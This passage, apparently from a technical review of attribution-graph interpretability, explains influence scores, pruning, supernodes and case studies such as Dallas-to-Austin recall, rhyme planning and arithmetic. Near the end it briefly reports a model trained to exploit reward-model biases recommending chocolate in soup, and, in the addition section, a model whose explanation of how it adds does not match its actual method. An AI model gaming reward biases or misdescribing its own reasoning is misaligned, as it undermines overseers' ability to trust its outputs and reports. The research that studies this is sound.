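The entry $B_{t,s}$ is the probability that a random walk backwards through the graph from the target $t$ passes through the node $s$. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's inputs, chosen with probability proportional to the size of its edge, until it reaches a node with no inputs. Every walk ends at a prompt token or an error node, so the influences of all tokens and error nodes sum to 1, as Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-Layer TopK*.

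The influences in the example also depend on the mediating features' other inputs. Suppose $m_1$ receives another +0.4 from a fifth node, $u$, so its activation is $1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0$. If $m_2$ has no other inputs, it receives 1.0 from $s$ and 1.0 from $m_1$, so its activation is also 2.0. The edges into $t$ are 0.6 from $s$, 2.0 from $m_1$ and −1.2 from $m_2$. Dividing their absolute values by their sum, 3.8, gives 0.158, 0.526 and 0.316. In the order of the table, the four paths from $s$ have influences of 0.158, 0.421, 0.158 and 0.126, which add up to 0.863. The direct path accounts for 18% of this total.

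That figure matches the gross share because of how the scaling works. Write $G_j$ for the sum of the absolute values of the edges into node $j$. Leaving biases aside, the influence of a path works out to

$$\frac{|E(p)|}{G_t} \prod_{m\, \in\, p} \frac{a_m}{G_m},$$

where the product runs over the path's mediating features. If all of a feature's inputs are positive, they sum to its activation, so $a_m / G_m$ is 1 and the path keeps its full weight. If some of its inputs cancel, the ratio is below 1, and every path through that feature shrinks relative to the direct path.

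Now suppose $m_1$ receives +2.4 and −2.0 from two other nodes instead of the single +0.4. Its activation is still 2.0, and every signed path from $s$ to $t$ has the same effect as before. But the absolute values of $m_1$'s inputs now sum to 6.0, so its ratio falls to one third. The influence of $s$ on $t$ drops from 0.863 to 0.498, and the direct path's share rises from 18% to 32%.

Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead of making them positive. This removes $m_2$'s effect on $t$ and gives another pair of figures.

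| Convention | Direct share if $m_1$ also receives +0.4 | Direct share if $m_1$ also receives +2.4 and −2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Net share | 54% | 54% |
| Gross share | 18% | 18% |
| Influence share, absolute values | 18% | 32% |
| Influence share, negative edges set to zero | 27% | 43% |

All of these are correct answers to slightly different questions, so a statement such as "a third of the effect is direct" means little without the convention used to calculate it.

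Influence is still a sensible basis for ranking. It stays bounded when a total is close to zero, and ranking by it keeps nodes whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel, which a ranking by signed totals would discard. It also accounts for indirect effects. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features on 20 prompts, influence predicted the change in the output better than a feature's direct edge to the logit did.

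### Paths of different lengths

The powers of $\hat{A}$ also show how many steps an effect typically takes. Ameisen and colleagues stop the series after $\ell$ steps and add up the influence that all prompt tokens have on the output by then:

$$P_\ell = \sum_{e} \left[ \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \cdots + \hat{A}^\ell \right]_{t,e},$$

where $e$ runs over the tokens of the prompt. They divide $P_\ell$ by the value it reaches when the series is complete and plot it against $\ell$. The resulting curve rises to 100%, and it rises sooner if short paths carry most of the influence. The average path length summarises the curve in one number, which Ameisen and colleagues use to compare dictionaries.

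If $s$ in the example were the only prompt token, the curve would reach 18% after one step, 85% after two and 100% after three, for an average of 1.96 edges. With the cancelling inputs to $m_1$, it would reach 32%, 92% and 100%, and the average would drop to 1.77. Path-length curves therefore depend on cancellation in the same way as influence shares do. Each step is one edge in the graph, even if that edge spans 15 layers of the model and passes through several attention heads.

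### The share that passes through one feature

A researcher may want to know how much of an effect passes through a particular feature, such as "Texas", whatever else lies on the path. The matrix of totals, $T = (I - W)^{-1} - I$, gives the answer. One multiplies the total effect of the source on the mediating feature by the total effect of that feature on the target:

$$E_{\text{through } m} = a_s\, T_{m,s}\, T_{t,m}.$$

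Because the graph has no loops, a path can visit $m$ only once, so the product includes every path through $m$ exactly once.

For $m_1$ in the example, the effect of $s$ on $m_1$ is 0.8 per unit. The effect of $m_1$ on $t$ is 1.0 directly and $0.5 \times (-0.6) = -0.3$ through $m_2$, or 0.7 in total. The effect of $s$ on $t$ through $m_1$ is then $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 1.12$, which is 100% of the total effect. This share is 100% even though the direct path has a net share of 54%, because the direct path (+0.60) and the path through $m_2$ alone (−0.60) cancel.

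The shares of different mediating features can't simply be added, because a path that visits two of them is counted twice. For example, the effect through $m_2$ is −1.08, and adding it to the effect through $m_1$ and the direct effect gives 0.64 instead of the true total of 1.12. To measure a group of features together, one can delete the whole group, recompute the total and subtract it from the original. Without $m_1$ and $m_2$, only the direct effect of 0.60 remains, so together they contribute 0.52, a net share of 46%. Their gross share is 82%. The same method works for influence if the other edges keep their original values. Rescaling those edges would reassign the deleted features' share to the remaining inputs.

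Hanna and Ameisen used a measure of this kind to study planning. Given a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to produce "a" or "an" before the noun. They measured the proportion of the total flow from the prompt to the logits that ran through features for the planned word, "accountant". The proportion was never large, probably because much of the flow goes through features that promote articles in general and so raise both logits. A mediating feature can thus determine which of two answers a model gives while carrying a small share of the influence on each.

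### Replacement and completeness scores

Influence also shows how much of a graph consists of features that people can inspect and how much comes from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores for this, and Zhuo and colleagues spell out the formulas. The replacement score is the total influence of the prompt tokens on the output:

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e} B_{t,e}.$$

Error nodes have no inputs, so a path that starts at a token can't contain one. The score is therefore the fraction of influence that travels all the way from the prompt to the output through features. The completeness score is more lenient. For each node $v$ that has inputs, let $f_v$ be the fraction of its scaled input that does not come from error nodes. Then

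$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}},$$

where the target itself counts with a weight of 1. A path that runs through five well-explained features and then ends in an error adds nothing to the replacement score, but those five features still raise the completeness score.

The definitions imply a simple relation between the two. In the backward walk, $1 - \text{Replacement}$ is the probability that the walk ends in an error, and $1 - \text{Completeness}$ is the average probability of hitting an error at each step. So for any one graph with a single target,

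$$1 - \text{Completeness} = \frac{1 - \text{Replacement}}{\bar{\ell}},$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average number of steps in a walk. If $s$ in the example is a prompt token and $u$, the source of the extra +0.4, is an error node, the replacement score is 0.86. Walks take 2.0 steps on average, so the completeness score is 0.93. A graph with longer paths can thus have a high completeness score and a low replacement score. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues obtained completeness scores of 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with per-layer ones, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

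Both scores are based on influence, so they also count inputs that cancel each other. If the +2.4 and −2.0 came from two error nodes, the errors would still add only a net 0.4 to $m_1$, but the replacement score would fall from 0.86 to 0.50 and the completeness score from 0.93 to 0.75. These lower scores may be appropriate, since two large unexplained inputs are more worrying than one small one, but neither score measures how much of the final logit is unexplained.

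A transcoder can score higher than another even if it imitates the model less accurately. Zhuo and colleagues trained four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and compared them on the same 100 prompts. Their own design, which keeps the 360 strongest features per token across all layers combined, scored highest, with 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness. The JumpReLU transcoder came second on both, at 0.589 and 0.897, although it had the largest reconstruction error of the four. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its high scores to its 452 active features per token, which let influence flow through more paths that avoid the error nodes.

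### Pruning

Ameisen and colleagues prune a raw graph in two stages. They first compute every node's influence on the output and keep the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total. They then recompute influence on the smaller graph, score each remaining edge by multiplying its scaled weight by the influence of the node it leads to, and keep the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total score. These thresholds, which they describe as arbitrary, typically reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Hanna and colleagues use the same thresholds as adjustable defaults in circuit-tracer.

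The 80% threshold does not mean that the graph explains 80% of the output. The influences of all nodes add up to more than 1, since a path with three mediating features contributes to the influence of each. To see what pruning costs, Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors and compute the completeness score again. For a prompt in which the 18-layer model completes an acronym, they report these results:

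| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04, while pruning from 55 to 27 removes far fewer nodes and lowers it by 0.12. The 27 most influential nodes still account for more than half of the input to the nodes that matter, which suggests that influence is quite concentrated, at least on this prompt.

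Pruning can also change the split between direct and indirect effects. In the example with the single +0.4, the influences on $t$ are 0.863 for $s$, 0.684 for $m_1$, 0.316 for $m_2$ and 0.137 for $u$, which add up to 2.0. The first two make up 77% of the sum, and adding $m_2$ would bring the share to 93%. The pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues keeps nodes only while the running total stays within the threshold, so with a threshold of 80% it drops $m_2$, which removes both negative paths. The remaining paths add up to 2.20 instead of 1.12, and the direct path's net share falls from 54% to 27%. Losing one node will rarely matter so much in a real graph, which has many more of them, but anyone who reports signed shares should compute them before pruning.

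Other groups have adapted the procedure. In their graphs for image models, Mazur and colleagues rank features from the text and image streams separately, so that one stream's features can't displace the other's, and they never prune error nodes. Their default settings cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of about ten. The relative gap between a feature's activity and the sum of its edges grows by about 4 percentage points on average. *ADAG* (2026), which builds graphs from MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, keeps each neuron whose attribution exceeds a set fraction of the target's value. The graph's size therefore depends on how many neurons exceed this threshold, not on a fixed share of the total.

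### Supernodes

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, and many of them do nearly the same job. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's first letter mattered, and all three features increased the activation of the same later features. They therefore merged the three into a supernode, a group of nodes treated as one unit. Their simplified diagrams show supernodes instead of single features.

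Members of a supernode should raise one another's activity and push later nodes in the same direction. The features $m_1$ and $m_2$ would make a bad supernode because one raises $t$ and the other lowers it. Their combined effect of +0.52 would hide one path that contributes +1.60 and two that contribute −1.08 in total.

To draw one edge between two supernodes, Ameisen and colleagues average over the members of the target group:

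$$A(N_t, N_s) = \sum_{j \in N_t} \frac{\phi_j}{\Phi} \left( \sum_{i \in N_s} A'_{j,i} \right), \qquad \Phi = \sum_{j \in N_t} \phi_j.$$

Here $N_s$ and $N_t$ are the source and target groups, $A'$ holds the scaled edge weights, and $\phi_j$ is the fraction of member $j$'s input that comes from outside its own group. A feature that gets most of its input from other members of its group has little weight in the average, so a long chain of near-identical features doesn't dominate it.

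Grouping nodes changes which paths count as direct. If a researcher merged $s$ and $m_1$ because both were "Dallas" features, the path from $s$ through $m_1$ to $t$, the largest of the four, would become part of a direct edge from "Dallas" to the target. Merging a feature's copies at different token positions has a similar effect. Mazur and colleagues do this because an image has over a thousand positions, and merging reduces the number of nodes about tenfold. It preserves the total but can hide contributions from different positions that cancel.

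Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand because no automatic method they tried covered all the groupings they needed. Manual grouping is slow and somewhat subjective. *ADAG* automates the grouping by computing a profile of each feature's attributions, clustering the features and generating a plain-language description of each cluster.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, instead group features by how they respond to a few related prompts. For the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a language model writes four or five variants. Fixed rules then assign each feature a role and a name based on the words where it peaks, and features that share both form a supernode. One feature in Gemma 2 2B peaked on "is" in the original sentence, so it looked like a detector for that word. In the variants it also peaked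 on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the rules labelled it as a feature for saying "capital".

This procedure placed 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph into eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A hand-annotated version used 21 features in five supernodes and scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement. The automatic version captures more of the graph but uses more than twenty times as many features, and the scores don't measure whether its labels are right.

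Birardi and Paulo therefore tested the labels by intervening on the model. They suppressed the features labelled for one state, its city and its capital, amplified those labelled for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. With Dallas, Texas and Austin as the target and the other 49 states as starting points, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the hand-made ones 38 times. Both tests used automatic groups for the starting states, so they compare only the labels for the target. Randomly chosen features never succeeded. About 100 features chosen only for their high influence succeeded at most 6 times, even though they had more total influence than the labelled groups.

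The same pattern held across all 2,450 pairs of states, where the labelled groups succeeded 73% of the time and the most influential features 4%. It was weaker for questions about painters' first names, at 19% and 7%. Birardi and Paulo searched for the best amplification strength for every method, so uneven tuning doesn't explain the gap. A likely reason is that many influential features do work that every such question requires, such as recognising that the answer should be a capital. Influence helps find the nodes that matter for a prediction, but it isn't enough to identify which of them distinguish Austin from any other capital.

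## What path weights have shown about how models compute answers

The best-known evidence comes from five prompts. For each, researchers traced the main paths in an attribution graph, then changed features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the paths implied. Ameisen and colleagues studied an acronym, a basketball player and a sum, and Lindsey and colleagues studied a state capital and a rhyming couplet. In most of these experiments, they reversed the sign of a feature's activation, and often multiplied it by up to 15 times, instead of setting it to zero. This disturbs the model more than removing the feature would, so the tests show whether a feature matters and what it does, but not how much of the effect it normally accounts for.

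### The capital of the state containing Dallas

On the Dallas prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. In the graph, "Dallas" features, with some help from "state" features, activate "Texas" features. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then raise the logit for "Austin" both directly and indirectly, through "say Austin" features, which promote that one answer.

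The shortcut is an edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that skips "Texas". The route from "Dallas" to the logit is still indirect because it goes through the "say Austin" features, but those features only pass on an answer the model has already reached. Telling one-step recall from two-step reasoning therefore requires checking whether a route includes "Texas", not just whether it is indirect.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features shut off, while "say a capital" stayed at 88% of its normal activity. The model's leading answers became two incorrect state capitals, Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, the model continued with words that weren't capitals.

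A stricter test replaces the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues took "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, added them to the Dallas prompt and suppressed "Texas". They did the same with four other places:

| Features that replaced "Texas" | Strength relative to their own prompt | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
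| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The "Dallas" features remained active, so their direct path to "say Austin" was still there, but it did not keep the answer at Austin. This is good evidence that the "Texas" step normally controls the answer. The new features were at least twice as strong as usual, though, so we can't tell from this how the two paths compare in an unmodified run. Features for places that aren't US states had to be strengthened the most, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into a circuit set up for states.

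### The acronym DAG

In the graph for the "National Digital Analytics Group" prompt, three words each supply a letter of "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for saying the word's first letter in the right place, such as "say _A" for "Analytics". These lead to "say DAG" features and to the logit. Each group of word features also has a direct edge to the logit that runs only through attention heads. "National" has hardly any influence, although its initial is part of the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, an effect the graph leaves out.

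Researchers tested the paths by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features.

The "Analytics" features act on the logit mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and beyond. In another experiment, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed what the "Analytics" features write from layer 1 up to a chosen end layer, using a technique that blocks knock-on effects within that range. The "say" features can still react if the range ends before layer 13, but if it covers them, they keep their old activations and only the direct effect is left. The graph therefore implies that the effect on the logit should level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range approaches the last layer. Ameisen and colleagues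 attribute the decrease to the blocking of knock-on effects.

### Michael Jordan's sport

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One route to this answer starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and runs through "say a sport" features, which raise the logits for basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at the name and runs through features for discussions of basketball, which raise the "basketball" logit and lower the "football" logit. The "Michael Jordan" and "sport" features also have direct edges to the "basketball" logit.

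Suppressing either starting group had a large effect on the logit but a much smaller one on the other group, so the two routes run in parallel. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the second route also had a large effect. Lindsey and colleagues found the same pair of routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One of these routes narrows the options to sports, and the other picks out a particular sport. Losing either one hurt the answer, so they are not redundant.

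A direct path from a supernode can begin after several steps that the diagram doesn't show. The direct edge from "Michael Jordan" looks like plain recall, with an attention head copying "basketball" from the name to the end of the sentence. Before that, the model processes the name through what Ameisen and colleagues describe as a complex set of mechanisms, which they put into one supernode. It includes a feature that responds to the pair of tokens, features for other celebrities, and one feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

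### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows separate routes for the last digit of the answer and its approximate size. In the first, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. In the second, features for numbers roughly the size of 36 and 59 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another route works at a precision between these two, and together the routes single out 95.

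Ameisen and colleagues call features such as "_6 + _9" lookup-table features, because they link a pair of digits to a result much as a memorised addition table does. They also explain why the model needs such a step. With attention held fixed, the pre-activation $h$ of a feature that reads the two numbers directly is a sum of one term for each number and a constant. It follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

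Suppose this feature should detect sums equal to 5, so it is active for 1+4 and 2+3. The left-hand side is then more than twice the activation threshold, so at least one term on the right must also exceed the threshold. The feature would therefore also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5. In general, no single feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers, so part of the computation has to go through intermediate features.

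The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "_6" features, the whole last-digit route weakened, while the magnitude route stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, whose last digit is what 9+9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing "_9" should leave 6+6 and give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading much into such numerology. The tens digit stayed correct both times, which supports the claim that the model computes the last digit separately, but the results don't show precisely what the last-digit route does when one of its inputs is missing.

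The same lookup feature also appears in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. Adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. Suppressing the feature had a weak direct effect on the output, but its indirect effect through features for sums and particular outputs was strong enough to change the prediction. Replacing it with a "_9 + _9" feature changed 1995 to 1998, which fits the 98 in the simpler problem.

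When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same lookup and magnitude features as before, so the model's explanation did not match its method.

### Planning a rhyme

Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An important part of the graph was at the newline token between the two lines, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then activated "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to wait until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

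Lindsey and colleagues report that when all but the last word of the second line was written, the model gave "rabbit" a probability of 81%. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features on the newline, this fell to 2%, and "habit" rose to 95%. In a related test that pushed the model towards "green", the intervention worked only at the newline token.

The planned word also affected the words before it. In a graph for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model's line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison and leads naturally to the new ending. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both original words, added "green" and let the model write 500 new lines, 73% ended in "green".

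Researchers added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" to the model's activations on a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the features in the other half, or the model may not always plan.

### Planning in models of different sizes

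Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning more systematically, using a definition with two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word at some point after the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. Being able to predict a future word from the model's internal state satisfies neither condition. For example, one could probably predict many future tokens of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but that model has no need to plan.

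Five Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters had to choose "a" or "an" before a planned noun such as "accountant". All five got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but only the largest did so for "an", and the two smallest always chose "a". In a similar task, which required "is" or "are" before a number, the small models produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number but did not use it to choose the verb.

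In the graphs, features for a planned word such as "accountant" activate features for saying "an". Setting the planned-word features to zero made "an" less likely where it was the correct article. Where a model had wrongly failed to choose "an", multiplying these features by five made it much more likely to choose correctly, even at 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models tend to choose anyway.

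Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature happens to raise the logit for "an" directly. They repeated the interventions while holding every other feature fixed, so that only direct effects remained. Setting the planning features to zero then did less harm, and boosting them lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. The planned word therefore affects the article largely through the "say an" features. On a Spanish version of the task with "el" and "la", however, the models had few planning features and the interventions had little effect.

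Rhyming couplets were harder. The 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme for about 60% of 985 first lines. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To look for backward planning, they removed the last word of each second line and tested whether the lines written with the changed features made the new rhyme easier to reach than the original lines did. They found no clear difference. In most of these graphs, the model uses the rhyme from the first line only near the end of the second. A few graphs from the larger models contained features for a specific word shortly before it appeared, such as "night" in "in the night".

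Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a method that needs no transcoder. They computed the average difference in a model's internal state between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, and added it at the end of a new first line. After the model wrote a second line, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the ending. In all 23 open models they tested (1 to 32 billion parameters), the new ending had the intended rhyme more often than chance. Since the model could no longer see the first line, the rest of the second line must have made that rhyme more likely.

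The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, so they could easily have missed a weak effect from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed it and compared the result with chance, which makes even a slight effect detectable. Like Hanna and Ameisen, they found weaker planning in smaller models. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and Watts (2025) found that Gemma 2 2B improvises on the same poem task where Claude had planned, and that it alternates between planning and improvising when writing code. How widespread planning appears to be therefore depends a good deal on how strong an effect must be to count as planning.

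Maar and colleagues also tested how the plan travels in Gemma 2 9B by copying the steered activity of two attention heads into an otherwise normal run. This reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. An attribution graph would count both heads' contributions as part of a single edge.

### What can be inferred from a pattern of weights

A large indirect share of a feature's effect suggests that a model computes an intermediate result only if the features on the path represent one. "Say Austin" features, for example, make a path longer without adding a step of reasoning. An indirect path can also involve memorisation, as the addition path does by including a memorised table. The evidence for an intermediate result is strongest when replacing the intermediate feature changes the answer to match, as happened when "California" replaced "Texas".

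A large direct share may mean that the model recalls a learned association, or that the transcoder missed a step. Suppose "Dallas" contributes 1 unit to the logit directly and 3 units through "Texas", so the direct share is 25%. If the transcoder had no "Texas" feature, those 3 units would reach the logit from an error node. The direct path would still carry 1 unit, but its share would be 100% because it would be the only visible path from "Dallas". One should therefore check how much of the output comes from error nodes before treating a high direct share as a sign of recall.

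When parallel routes carry the same information, as the "Texas" route and the shortcut from "Dallas" seem to do, they may be redundant. When they carry different information, as with Michael Jordan or the two parts of a sum, each may supply a different part of the answer. Researchers can't always tell these cases apart from the weights alone, but they often can by removing one route at a time. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes on almost every prompt, so a graph with only one clear path may well have been heavily simplified.

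Features that contribute a small share of the effect can still determine the answer, as in the choice between "a" and "an". Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of the model that had learned to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One of these biases favoured chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for the biases contributed to this answer directly and through "baking ingredients" features. Features for ordinary recipes contributed more, but suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

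### How representative the cases are

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these examples because they worked, and call their published cases "a biased sample". They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, they believe they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions, and they tried to run these tests only after choosing which cases to study. This makes it less likely that they picked examples because the interventions came out well. Their selection is still biased towards prompts with readable graphs, which a model may also solve in unusually tidy ways. The cases are best read as existence proofs, as they intended. They show that a model can use an intermediate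 "Texas" step, but not that it answers most such questions this way. Birardi and Paulo provide broader evidence for this one kind of question in another model, where most of their swaps between US states succeeded.

### Detecting reasoning errors from graph structure

Another way to avoid hand-picked examples is to compute many graphs and test whether they predict anything. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, did this for the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B. They built a graph for each step of the model's solutions and reduced it to statistics such as the number of active features, the average influence of the nodes and the density of the connections. They then trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was correct.

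The researchers used Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A program checked the steps in the first two sets. A larger language model labelled the GSM8K steps, and the researchers reviewed a substantial part of its labels by hand. The scores below are AUROC values, which measure how often the classifier rates a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50.

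| Task | Best method without graphs | Graph classifier | Graph classifier trained on one other task (best result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 58.8 | 75.9 | 61.6 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 76.5 | 92.5 | 69.6 |
| GSM8K | 62.6 | 70.2 | 57.0 |

The graph classifier did better than all ten alternatives on every task, including methods based on the model's confidence and simple classifiers trained on its internal states. Graphs therefore contain information about errors across many examples, not just those selected for being readable. The classifier is still too inaccurate for practical use on word problems, where catching 95% of the wrong steps meant also flagging about 80% of the correct ones. When trained on one task and tested on another, it usually did worse than the best method without graphs, so errors in different kinds of reasoning seem to produce different patterns in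 the graphs. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance, with scores of 90.5 on arithmetic and 70.6 on GSM8K.

These results are evidence about whole graphs more than about individual paths. On the arithmetic task, Zhao and colleagues removed one group of statistics at a time. The score fell from 92.5 to 88.3 without the nodes' activations and influence, to 89.6 without overall measures such as the number of active features and the model's confidence, and only to 90.9 without the statistics on paths and connections. The first group also depends partly on paths, because a node's influence is a sum over paths.

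Zhao and colleagues also used a graph to correct an error. Given the expression (7*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly computed 5+9=14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7 first. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero and let the model continue, it added 7 to get 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. In another case they fixed an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. They present both repairs as a proof of concept, and two cases are too few to tell how often a single feature causes an error.

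## How the choice of features changes which paths appear

The graphs for Dallas, the acronym and the rhyme all use features from cross-layer transcoders. With a different set of features, some of their direct paths would have been indirect and vice versa, even with the same model, prompt and answer.

### How the same effect can be 20% or 100% direct

Suppose the first MLP in a model writes a vector that represents "Copenhagen", and the second MLP reads it and adds more of the same vector. A per-layer transcoder needs one feature in each layer to reproduce this. Suppose the first feature, $c_1$, has an activation of 2. The weights per unit of activation are 0.8 from $c_1$ to the second feature, $c_2$, 1.0 from $c_2$ to a target $t$, and 0.2 from $c_1$ directly to $t$. The direct effect is then $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ and the indirect effect is $2 \times 0.8 \times 1.0 = 1.6$, so the direct path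 accounts for 20% of the total effect.

In a cross-layer transcoder, $c_1$ can write to the outputs of both MLPs. If its decoder vector for the second layer is 0.8 times the decoder vector of $c_2$, it writes exactly what $c_2$ used to write, so $c_2$ is unnecessary. The weight from $c_1$ to $t$ becomes $0.2 + 0.8 \times 1.0 = 1.0$, and the whole effect of 2.0 is direct.

Both transcoders reproduce both MLPs perfectly here, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between the two splits. But the sparsity penalty is lower for the cross-layer version, since one strongly active feature adds about half as much to the penalty as two do. The two features can be merged only if $c_1$ alone determines $c_2$. If $c_2$ fired only when the prompt also asked for a country, the CLT would need a separate feature for that condition, and the indirect path would reappear.

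An edge that passes through an attention head counts as direct because transcoders have no features for the head's output. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that researchers could learn such features or replace whole attention layers, as they already do with MLPs. Either change could add a node in the middle of what is now a single direct edge.

### The Copenhagen chain

Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on the 18-layer model, using 10 million features for each. One of their prompts was the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark". The average path was 2.3 edges long in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. The PLT graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, all of these features collapsed into features in the first layer.

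On one reading, the CLT has removed repetition. Seven nodes that all mean "Copenhagen" are little more informative than one, and someone would otherwise have to merge them by hand. A long chain is also easily broken. If a single feature is missing, a researcher tracing backwards gets stuck there, a problem that Ameisen and colleagues call chain-breaking. If a dictionary lacked one in ten of the features it needed, at random, a path with one mediating feature would be intact 90% of the time, but a path with six only 53%.

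The scores from the example graphs fit this explanation. The CLT and PLT graphs have similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). The relation between the two scores implies that a backward walk reaches an error about 20% of the time at each step in the CLT graph and 22% of the time in the PLT graph. Walks last about 2.0 steps in the CLT graph and 2.9 in the PLT graph. If the PLT walks were as short as the CLT walks, the PLT replacement score would be about 0.57. Most of the CLT's advantage in replacement score on this prompt therefore comes from shorter walks rather than from a lower chance of error at each step.

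The other reading is that the CLT graph omits steps the original model takes. In the PLT graph, some Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through the later layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. If these interactions also occur in the original model, the CLT gets the right output by a different mechanism, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

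Suppressing the Denmark features in the middle layers of the original model would help distinguish the two readings. If the exchange is real, whatever represents Copenhagen in later layers should weaken. The CLT graph implies no such drop, because a Copenhagen feature's writes to all later layers are already fixed in the first layer. A PLT also only imitates the model, but it has the same layer-by-layer structure, so its chain deserves some weight as evidence. A CLT alone is probably not enough to show how often a model revisits an intermediate result.

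Ameisen and colleagues found that some CLT features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last, and most fall somewhere in between. A feature that writes mainly to a few layers behaves much like a PLT feature, while one that writes strongly through to the last layer can replace a long chain of PLT features. Switching from one kind of graph to the other can therefore change the direct share of an effect a great deal for one feature and hardly at all for another.

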